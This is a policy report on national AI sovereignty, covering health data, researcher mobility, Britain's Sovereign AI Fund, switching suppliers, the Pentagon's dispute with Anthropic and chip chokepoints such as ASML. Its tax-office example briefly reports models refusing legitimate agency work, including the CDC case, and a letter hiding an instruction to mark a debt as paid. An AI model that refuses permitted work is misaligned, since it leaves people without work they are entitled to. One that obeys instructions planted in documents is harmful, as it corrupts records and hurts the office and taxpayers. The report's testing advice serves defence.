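A data holder keeps more if it sells use of the data without giving up the original. Moorfields' scans were still available after the DeepMind project, and in 2023 researchers there and at University College London published RETFound, an open model trained on 1.6 million eye images, mostly from the hospital. Hospitals also keep producing new data. Developers need recent scans when hospitals buy new scanners, and they need records the model has not seen to prove that it works on local patients. A hospital can charge for these each time, unless it has already signed them away.

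The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) recommends intellectual property rules that stop overseas suppliers from being the only ones to profit from NHS data. It also criticises Britain's agreements with leading AI companies for securing access without building domestic capacity. The UK government is developing a National Data Library to make public data easier to use. Subject to approval, it also plans to spend up to £160 million over four years on datasets and other shared resources, according to its *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*.

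For continuity, national data secures only the records themselves. It helps more with renewal, as Singapore showed by changing SEA-LION's base model more than once. Data may also give a country leverage to win better terms from a company, but it would have little effect on a government order, and Icelandic text was of no interest to the US government when it cut off foreigners in June 2026.

### Where AI researchers train and work

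MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. It treated these researchers as roughly the top fifth of the field. As undergraduates, 47 per cent had studied in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Among the top 2 per cent, 57 per cent worked in the United States, 12 per cent in China and 8 per cent in Britain.

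China is keeping more of its graduates than it used to. Its share of the top fifth of researchers was 11 per cent in 2019, when the American share was 59 per cent. In 2025 Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. But researchers who have already moved abroad tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

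Fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026), though the figure depends heavily on who counts as "top".

People are the most mobile of the five things a state can try to control. Chips stay in the building until they wear out, weights and data remain at home even if somebody copies them abroad, and deployment rules apply for as long as the government keeps them. But a researcher can resign and take her knowledge with her, and democratic governments generally cannot stop her. China has reportedly told some leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, but a country that does this may find it harder to attract foreign researchers.

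Researchers can leave national control without emigrating. Three researchers in Zurich left Google for OpenAI in late 2024 and then went to Meta in mid-2025, so American companies competed for their work while they were based in Switzerland. A company can also hire a team without buying its employer, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the start-up Inflection's staff. Moving to a leading company doesn't guarantee access to its models, since the June order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using them.

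### What retention policies have achieved

The best evidence on talent programmes comes from outside AI. China's Young Thousand Talents programme offered scientists abroad generous funding to return. A 2023 study in *Science* found that it attracted good researchers but that the very best tended to decline. Those who returned later published more papers as senior authors than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, largely because they had more money and bigger teams. This suggests that governments get more from funding laboratories than from paying scientists to move.

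Canada announced a national AI strategy in 2017 with C$125 million in funding, part of which paid for research chairs at institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. The chairs helped keep well-known academics in Canada and attract others. Canada had less success keeping companies. In 2020 the American firm ServiceNow bought Element AI, a Montreal start-up with prominent academic founders and public support.

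Visas help people who already want to come. CSET estimated in 2019 that more than 80 per cent of foreigners with AI-related doctorates from American universities were still in the country five years later, so access to good jobs may matter more than the visa. Britain's fund offers each company it invests in ten free visas for research staff, with decisions within one working day. A five-year visa costs about £6,000 including the health surcharge. Covering that cost removes a nuisance, but the amount is tiny compared with salaries at the leading American companies.

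### DeepMind and Arm

DeepMind and Arm are the obvious examples of foreign-owned companies with talent in Britain. Arm designs the processors in nearly all smartphones and, increasingly, in data centres. Both companies still have their headquarters in Britain, and ministers count them as national strengths. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), the AI minister pointed to Arm in Cambridge and to DeepMind's researchers in King's Cross, some of whom work on Google's Gemini models.

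Britain gains jobs, taxes and experienced people from DeepMind. Former staff have founded new British companies, including two that the state now supports. But Google decides what happens to DeepMind's work. The founders tried for years to win more independence, and Google ended those talks in 2021. If the US government issued an order against Gemini on the same terms as its June order, British engineers in King's Cross could lose access to a model they had helped to build.

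The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for £24 billion and made legally binding promises to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British workforce within five years. Those promises expired in 2021, and in March 2022 Arm announced plans to cut up to 15 per cent of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. A sale to Nvidia had collapsed the month before, after regulators in several countries, including Britain, objected. British ministers then lobbied for a London stock market listing, but SoftBank chose New York.

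Arm's case also shows that a state keeps some power over a foreign-owned company operating in its territory. In 2022 Arm reportedly declined to sell its most advanced data-centre designs to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences. British law mattered because the designs came from Arm's British operations. British ministers can also block a sale like DeepMind's under the National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, but they cannot stop the staff from leaving afterwards.

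### Britain's £500 million fund

The British government launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to keep future companies like DeepMind and Arm in Britain. Sovereign AI's strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), calls both companies successes but says British firms have too often had to raise capital abroad. The fund makes early investments, typically of £1 million to £10 million, alongside private investors and on commercial terms. The government does not expect it to replace foreign cloud providers.

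The fund also gives start-ups time on public supercomputers, up to a million GPU hours each. UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* names the first six recipients, including Cosine, which builds coding models for defence, and Doubleword, which helps organisations run models on their own systems. A million hours is equivalent to the whole Bristol machine for just over a week. Under the assumptions used earlier for training runs, it amounts to:

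10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a fifth of what the Swiss model Apertus needed and an eightieth of 10^26. It is plenty for a specialised model in biology or programming, but far too little for a frontier model.

The programme first invested in Callosum, whose software spreads AI work across different kinds of chips. It was among the backers when Callosum raised $100 million in August (Dina, 2026, *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*). It then invested in Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, and after that in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2021. Later investments include the chip designers OLIX and Fractile. Through Isomorphic, part of the money meant to reduce foreign dependence has gone to a company with an American parent.

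The terms do little to keep these companies in Britain. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* notes that the fund does not require them to stay and relies on incentives. That is probably sensible, since a strict rule might put off the strongest founders. The fund can take a right of first refusal, which gives it a chance to invest in a company's next funding round but does not let it veto a sale. Its stakes are also unlikely to be large. In November it invested in Agon, a defence company worth $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). At that valuation, £10 million would buy about 3 per cent.

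Britain's bigger weakness may be in funding companies as they expand. Travers Smith argues that the country has enough money for start-ups but too little for this later stage. According to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*, a parliamentary committee found the same weakness in July and linked it to British breakthroughs being "commercialised abroad". The EU's planned Scaleup Europe Fund has €5 billion and is meant to make investments of €100 million or more. The October Budget gave the British fund another £140 million, which helps but doesn't change its scale.

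Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reports that in September 2026 a group of executives asked for at least £20 billion over five years, forty times the fund's original size. The sums are not directly comparable, because the £20 billion would include procurement guarantees and co-investment. The executives mainly wanted computing, power, data centres and networks for government, defence and strategic industry, though they also asked for support for British models. Some signatories, such as BT and the American hardware maker HPE, could expect to sell part of this infrastructure.

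The proposal would cost £4 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of what the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. It would do far more for continuity than the fund if British operators ran the machines. The fund seems more likely to help with renewal, because it pays for people to learn to build models and chips.

### Which people a country would need

If a foreign supplier stopped serving a country, the most useful people at first would be system administrators and engineers who could install an open-weight model, connect it to hospital records and fix it when it failed. They are much easier to train and keep than star researchers, but few talent programmes target them. Some would have to work inside government, which also needs skilled staff to test models for danger.

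Renewing a model requires a team that has trained a large one from beginning to end, and such teams are rare. South Korea and Switzerland have them. Britain has many people with this experience, though a large share of them work for Google. They could build a British model if someone hired them and supplied the chips, but the government could not order them to do it.

Talent gives a state leverage only if other countries cannot easily get the same work elsewhere. DeepMind's London staff are valuable enough that Google cares how Britain treats them. But if ministers tried to use them to pressure Washington, Google could offer the researchers jobs in Zurich or California, and many could accept.

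## What does control over deployment secure?

A country that makes no chips and trains no models can still decide which AI its own services use, on what terms, and how to switch it off or replace it. This control over deployment costs far less than a data centre or a national model, but a government has to do most of the work in advance, because a ministry that has never tried a second model will not have one ready if its supplier stops providing service.

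### Rules, contracts and spare systems

| Instrument | What the government decides | Effect once a foreign stop order arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | Which systems public bodies may buy | None, though good rules reduce what the order can reach |
| Local hosting | Where the system runs and who operates it | Service continues if local staff can run it alone |
| Contract terms | Notice, inspection, help with leaving | Little, because the order overrides the contract |
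| Tested fallback | What takes over in an emergency | Service continues, usually at lower quality |
| Second supplier | Who else can do the work | Service continues if the order does not cover the second supplier |
| Blocking order | Which services must stop | None |

Procurement rules have an effect before anyone signs a contract. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions. It graded bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty, including who owns the provider, whose courts can give it orders and where its technology comes from. Bidders had to reach a minimum level on all eight.

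Contract terms matter more for everyday control than for emergencies. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, calls for audit authority over the hundreds of AI systems in British hospitals, welfare offices and councils that can be accessed only with the vendor's consent. A buyer can write a right to inspect into its next contract without waiting for the legal powers over developers that some governments want. Public bodies can also negotiate long notice periods for the retirement of models. Suppliers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and Anthropic, for instance, promises customers at least 60 days' notice. A service that uses closed models will therefore have to switch every year or two, even without a dispute.

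The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps customers with planned moves away from a cloud provider, but it would not have helped anyone during the June shutdown. It generally requires providers to let a customer leave with no more than two months' notice and to complete the transfer within 30 days.

Control over deployment also lets a state block a service. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information and age checks. In January 2025 the authority ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot service, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open weights and run them. A state can block a website or an app fairly easily, and it can tell its own hospitals what not to install, but it has little control over copies of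 a model on private machines.

### The Alan Turing Institute's roadmap

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, has proposed combining several of these instruments. Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reported in October that George Williamson, who leads the institute, wanted Britain to have its own AI so it would not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off. In its roadmap, published on 18 November 2026, the institute calls the approach "resilience through optionality", which means keeping enough alternatives ready that no single supplier can stop a service by leaving.

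Organisations in at-risk sectors would use two suppliers from different countries and practise switching between them. If both failed, they would turn to a fallback hosted in Britain. Britain would also build a medium-sized open-weight model, with the first version due in late 2027.

The requirement that suppliers come from different countries is the most important detail. In an invented example, a supplier has a 4 per cent chance of stopping service in a given year, half from trouble at that company alone and half from orders that would stop every supplier in its country. If a second supplier comes from the same country, the chance of losing both is still about 2 per cent. If it comes from another country and its risk is the same but independent, the chance falls to 0.16 per cent (0.04 × 0.04), about a thirteenth as much.

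That advantage disappears if the two suppliers depend on the same service. If Washington ordered an American cloud company to stop serving a customer, the customer would lose a French model running on that cloud along with the American one. Buyers would need to know who owns the model, who runs the servers and what the product is built on, and suppliers do not always tell them. The choice is also narrow. A British hospital wanting a good non-American closed model could look at Mistral in France, but the other options are weaker or, in the case of Chinese services, politically difficult.

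Rehearsal is probably the best value in the plan. An EU law that has applied since January 2025 already requires European banks to prepare exit plans for their critical technology suppliers. Rehearsal also helps in ordinary cases, such as an outage, a price rise or a retired model, so an organisation benefits even if no government ever issues an order. *Locked in*, a paper from the London think tank IPPR, treats a cut-off of critical systems as a realistic possibility, which is a fair description after June but not a forecast.

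Britain appears to have enough computing power to train its planned model. If the model needed as much computation as Apertus, the Swiss model, the whole Bristol supercomputer could train it in about 38 days at the efficiency assumed for earlier examples. But it would come out a year after the roadmap, so until then any British fallback has to use somebody else's weights. Those weights would keep a service running just as well as British ones, so the British model would mainly help with renewal if foreign developers stopped publishing, provided the British team kept its skills by training a new version every year or so.

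### Moving a tax office to another model

A hypothetical tax office receives 10 million letters a year. It uses a closed foreign model to sort each letter, pick out the taxpayer's reference number and any sums of money, and draft a reply for an official to check. The supplier then has to stop serving foreign customers, so the office moves to an open-weight model on its own servers.

The connections between the model and the office's other software will probably break first. The old model returned results as a form with named fields. The new one sometimes adds a polite sentence before the form, so the case-handling program rejects the message. The written instructions that engineers spent months adjusting for the old model now give worse results. The supplier keeps any extra training that the office paid for. If the office used the supplier's software to turn each passage of its tax manuals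 into a list of numbers for searching, it has to process every passage again, because another model's numbers are not comparable.

The new model may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a general commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A tax office gets letters about fraud, threats and suicide, and a model with cautious safeguards could refuse to process the most urgent ones.

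Once the software works, the office has to measure errors again. Suppose the old model sent 2 per cent of letters to the wrong team and managers will accept up to 3 per cent from the new one. The margin of error for a sample of n letters is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ n)

A test on 200 past letters has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, too wide to tell an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 3. Testing 2,000 letters cuts the margin to about 0.6 points. The larger test is worth the effort because each percentage point is 100,000 misdirected letters a year.

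A model with a low average error rate can still do badly on particular kinds of letter. If 1 per cent of letters are in Welsh, a sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of them. Even if the model sorts all 20 correctly, its true error rate on Welsh letters could be as high as 14 per cent. The office needs a larger, separate sample of Welsh letters, and separate samples for handwritten letters, foreign addresses and unusual taxes. It also has to check whether the new model would follow an instruction hidden in a letter, such as a request to mark the debt as paid.

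Engineers would normally run both models side by side for a few weeks and compare their answers. After a sudden cut-off there is no old model to compare with, so the office needs to have saved test letters and correct answers beforehand. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, argues similarly in *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* that defence buyers who cannot identify a model's failures themselves have to rely on the vendor.

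The office can move to the new model in stages. It could use the model to sort letters from the first day, since staff can redirect a misplaced one, and have officials write replies themselves until testing is finished. It should probably wait longer before using the model in fraud investigations. It would also have less capacity, because few offices will pay for enough spare chips to handle the rush before the January filing deadline.

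### The Pentagon and a supplier it did not trust

American government agencies had to make unplanned moves like this in February 2026, when their own government ordered them to stop using Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. The order followed a dispute over the terms of use. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

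Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated AI's surveillance capabilities.

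On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

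Civilian agencies moved fast. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, after the order, the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon took about six months, despite its huge budget, friendly alternative suppliers and advance notice. It said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, a system that helps the military choose targets.

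Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures in March | Refused to suspend the designation in April |
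| Main ruling | Unlawful retaliation and no proper basis, 27 August | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. She also found a technical flaw in their case. A Pentagon memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It plans to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

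The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was more worried about what Anthropic builds into the model before delivery. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing work for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably doubt whether the model would perform as needed. He had already said at the hearing in May that "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

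The ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic, since every AI company trains some restrictions into its models. CCIA, a technology trade body that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors uncertain about what else might count as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

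A foreign government has all of the Pentagon's reasons for concern and fewer ways to act on them. Its copy of a model may be safe from interference, as the Pentagon's was, but the supplier decides how the next version behaves. Neither the British nor the German defence ministry could use the Defense Production Act against an American company. Washington could also order the company to cut off either ministry, which it was never going to do to its own army. The Pentagon probably benefited most from its choice of suppliers. It already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI announced a new agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The blacklisting, by contrast, brought months of litigation and one finding that it was illegal.

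### The prosecutor's email

The best-known European case of a lost service involved ordinary email. In February 2025 Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Such sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to provide services to the person named, and wilful violations can lead to prison. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

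Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended services to the court as a whole, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It later told The New York Times that it had made the decision about Khan's email in consultation with the court, and had since changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, their accounts stayed open.

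It is not publicly clear who disabled the account, or how much choice Microsoft thought it had. This matters for judging Microsoft, but much less for judging the court's dependence on an American supplier. If court officials agreed to the disconnection, they did so because American sanctions put their supplier at legal risk. The judges' experience is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that a company can read sanctions narrowly when it wants to. Other American companies did not do so, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who was sanctioned that August, described losing accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal.

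The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. Because the code is open, others could maintain it if that company stopped.

### What a cloud company can promise

American cloud companies have responded to European worries with unusually specific commitments. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to write this into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend service. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, to keep running without a connection to the rest of the company,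 and gives staff in the EU their own copy of the source code. Google sells offline versions of its cloud and of Gemini.

The promise to sue is the weakest of these. Microsoft has a record of resisting its government, as over the emails in Dublin, but a company normally has to obey an order until a judge suspends it. Anthropic's two cases give a rough idea of how long that takes. The California court blocked the measures against the company within three weeks. The appeals court refused to block them and took 200 days to rule against the company. In April it had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A European ministry could expect its interests to carry even less weight than an American company's.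 Anthropic also complied with the June order the same evening it arrived.

European courts cannot fully protect customers through contract law when American sanctions lead a provider to cut them off. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli Iran's Hamburg branch after the United States restored sanctions on the bank. EU law forbids European companies to comply with those sanctions. But in December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that judges asked to annul such a cancellation must also weigh the losses the company would face. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. If a German company can cite American penalties as a reason to drop a customer, an American one will have a stronger case. Most cloud contracts also excuse a provider from doing what the law forbids, so a customer may not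 get compensation.

Legal pressure from a customer can still work when the supplier has some choice. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and other accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Neither Indian law nor the US government required the suspension, so Microsoft could reverse it without defying its own government.

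Commitments that put code, keys and staff in other hands give a government more security than promises about what a company will do under pressure. If Amazon's German subsidiary has the servers, the source code and engineers who live in the EU, a German court can order those engineers to keep the system running, and they would be able to. A European partner with Microsoft's code in Switzerland, by contrast, would first have to learn to operate an enormous system that Microsoft's own staff change every day. In both cases, fixes and new features from the United States would stop. A government negotiating one of these contracts should therefore ask to see the local team run the service for at least a week with the connection to the parent company switched off, and the contract should set a date for the next test.

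## Which kinds of control give a country bargaining power?

A country has bargaining power only if the other side would lose enough from a dispute to hold back or offer something to end it. Most of what governments buy as sovereign AI instead helps them cope with being cut off, as when a tax office rehearses switching to another model in case it loses access to a foreign one. Switzerland could keep running its Apertus model during an American embargo, but this would not give the United States a reason to avoid imposing one. Taiwan makes the chips that American AI companies need most, but it could hardly risk halting sales because it relies on the United States for its defence.

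### ASML and the American parts inside it

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind. Its monopoly is the best-known example of a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others need and cannot soon replace. ASML also dominates sales of older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which can make chips a few generations behind the most advanced. Among middle powers, meaning influential states other than the United States and China, the Netherlands should therefore be the most likely to have leverage over AI.

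From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch to restrict sales of DUV immersion lithography machines to China. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with senior former officials from both governments. The Dutch appeared to do well at first. Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, in October 2022, which a senior Commerce Department official called a "down payment". After the two governments reached a deal in January 2023, ASML kept shipping to China for another year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

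Dylan found that this gave less leverage than it seemed to. The Dutch and US governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences for the more advanced machines in January 2024, after Washington complained about the scale of the shipments. In October 2023 the United States had also claimed authority over some less advanced ASML machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch adopted the same limits a year later, which returned the licensing to The Hague but kept the policy Washington wanted.

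American law can reach ASML because so much of its technology is American. The light source for its EUV machines comes from San Diego, it makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and it uses chips designed with American software. The United States could have used these links to impose controls from the start. One former official called this threat a "pistol on the table". None of the former American officials mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. They mainly wanted to maintain good relations within the alliance. They may understate how much the Dutch worried them, but the order of events supports their account.

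It would also be hard to aim a Dutch embargo at the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so depriving Nvidia would mean cutting off Taiwan. In *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) put ASML's sales of its most advanced machines at around 40 a year, starting at roughly $220 million each. A complete halt would therefore cost ASML at least $8.8 billion a year in sales. They think losing one of its few main markets could bring the company down.

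The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, is testing the Dutch position again. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls itself. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

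The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 26 November, in response to a US bill to curb ASML's sales, that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, reports this plan, citing Reuters. By early December the Dutch parliament had written to Congress, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was seeking European support (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). The Dutch are relying on persuasion and, failing that, on the EU's market. Withholding ASML's machines would endanger the company they are trying to protect.

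### Taiwan's foundries and South Korea's memory

Taiwan has used its chips as a threat, though against a much weaker country. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the plan within days, after South Africa asked for talks.

Taiwan's dealings with the United States also show how much bargaining power TSMC gives it. Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wanted half of the chips that Americans use to be made in American factories, and Taiwan publicly refused to promise that. In January 2026 the two governments agreed on a tariff of 15 per cent, down from 20, and Taiwanese companies agreed to invest $250 billion in the United States. Taiwan's chips probably earned it better terms, but part of what it gave in return was help building chip factories in America, which will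 weaken its control over the chip supply over time.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. This has helped the country attract deals, including Nvidia's promise in October 2025 to supply it with more than 260,000 chips. But the companies' position in the market did little to protect their large factories in China, which use American equipment. In August 2025 the US government withdrew the companies' standing permission to supply those factories, and later replaced it with one-year approvals.

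In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers and display makers need. Korean factories kept running, their owners found other suppliers, and Japanese producers lost business. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after a new Korean government offered its own settlement of the dispute.

### Two Chinese embargoes that worked

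China has had more success. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes cheap, simple chips for cars and other products. American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia should replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid trade restrictions, according to a court filing reported by the Associated Press (2025). China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world faced shortages.

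China began to allow exports again in November, and the Dutch suspended their order on the 19th. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called China's measures "a show of goodwill". The Netherlands makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, but it backed down in about seven weeks over some of the simplest chips because carmakers could not approve a replacement quickly enough.

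China also processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets, motors and electronics. After China announced broad new controls on them in October 2025, the United States agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls, and the United States put a one-year pause on a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

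Dylan sets three conditions for a country to gain leverage from an asset. Leading powers must be unable to replace the asset easily, they must lose more from a cut-off than the country imposing it, and the country must be able to withstand their retaliation for long enough. China met all three in the autumn of 2025. The Netherlands meets only the first with ASML, because the United States could retaliate with its own controls on technology, finance or military support.

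### What a large market can demand

A country without a chokepoint may still have bargaining power if companies want to keep it as a customer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes middle powers as states that host no leading developer but can still influence how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. The EU has used this power through its AI Act, which has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the accompanying code of practice.

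These rules set conditions for selling in Europe, but they do not require anyone to sell there. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it kept models that handle images out of the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. The rules also could not stop an American export order, and neither could a contract.

Governments have had mixed results when using market access as leverage against the US government. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they opposed his plans for Greenland. The EU prepared its own tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and he withdrew the threat within days. Falling share prices and talks with NATO may have mattered as much as the EU's response, but the episode suggests that a market of 450 million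 people can make a US government reconsider.

Britain alone cannot do the same. Sim and colleagues put its share of world demand for cloud services at about 3 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of British customers change cloud provider in a year, so a threat to leave would not be very convincing. Brazil, the largest market in Latin America, has had modest success. Song and colleagues report that Microsoft's $2.7 billion and Amazon's $1.8 billion investments there come with requirements on reinvestment, local facilities and compliance. These conditions bring jobs and data centres to Brazil, but the companies still run the data centres.

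### Energy, money and skills

The UAE has plenty of energy and capital, and it has used them to get American chips. Song and colleagues describe the bargain as secure access to frontier computing in return for accepting export controls and limits on collaboration with China. G42 had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies and begun to remove Chinese equipment. The UAE made these concessions, like its American investments, in advance, and the chips still need licences.

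Cheap electricity is valuable to AI companies while grids elsewhere are full, but several countries can offer it. Song and colleagues mention Norway, Saudi Arabia and France, and a company that fell out with one could build its next site in another. Before a data centre is built, an energy-rich country has more influence than an ordinary customer does. It keeps some of that influence afterwards because it can tax or seize the site. Data centres are also easy to attack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's use of drones to target them as one way for an adversary to reduce a country's AI power.

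Buying shares does not guarantee access to models. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, but the June order covered all foreigners, including shareholders.

The United States has made the clearest use of scarce skills to put pressure on another country. Its October 2022 rules required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants. The rules worked because the engineers' knowledge could not be replaced quickly, but they also gave Chinese companies a reason to train their own engineers.

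Middle powers are more likely to gain from skilled officials than from withdrawing engineers. Dylan's interviewees credited the Dutch with a small team that could argue over technical details with the Americans. Skill in testing AI models may likewise persuade developers to share them early, though governments can use that skill only while developers are willing to give them access.

### Four strategies

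**Some argue that a country should build the whole supply chain at home.** Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power. A country can buy excellent foreign fighter jets, but unless it can design and build its own, it will always depend on a partner for the next generation. Satellite navigation supports this view. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) notes that the possibility of losing the American GPS signal led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Supporters can argue that critics would have called Galileo wasteful too, and that a country that waits until it is cut off to start building will be years too late.

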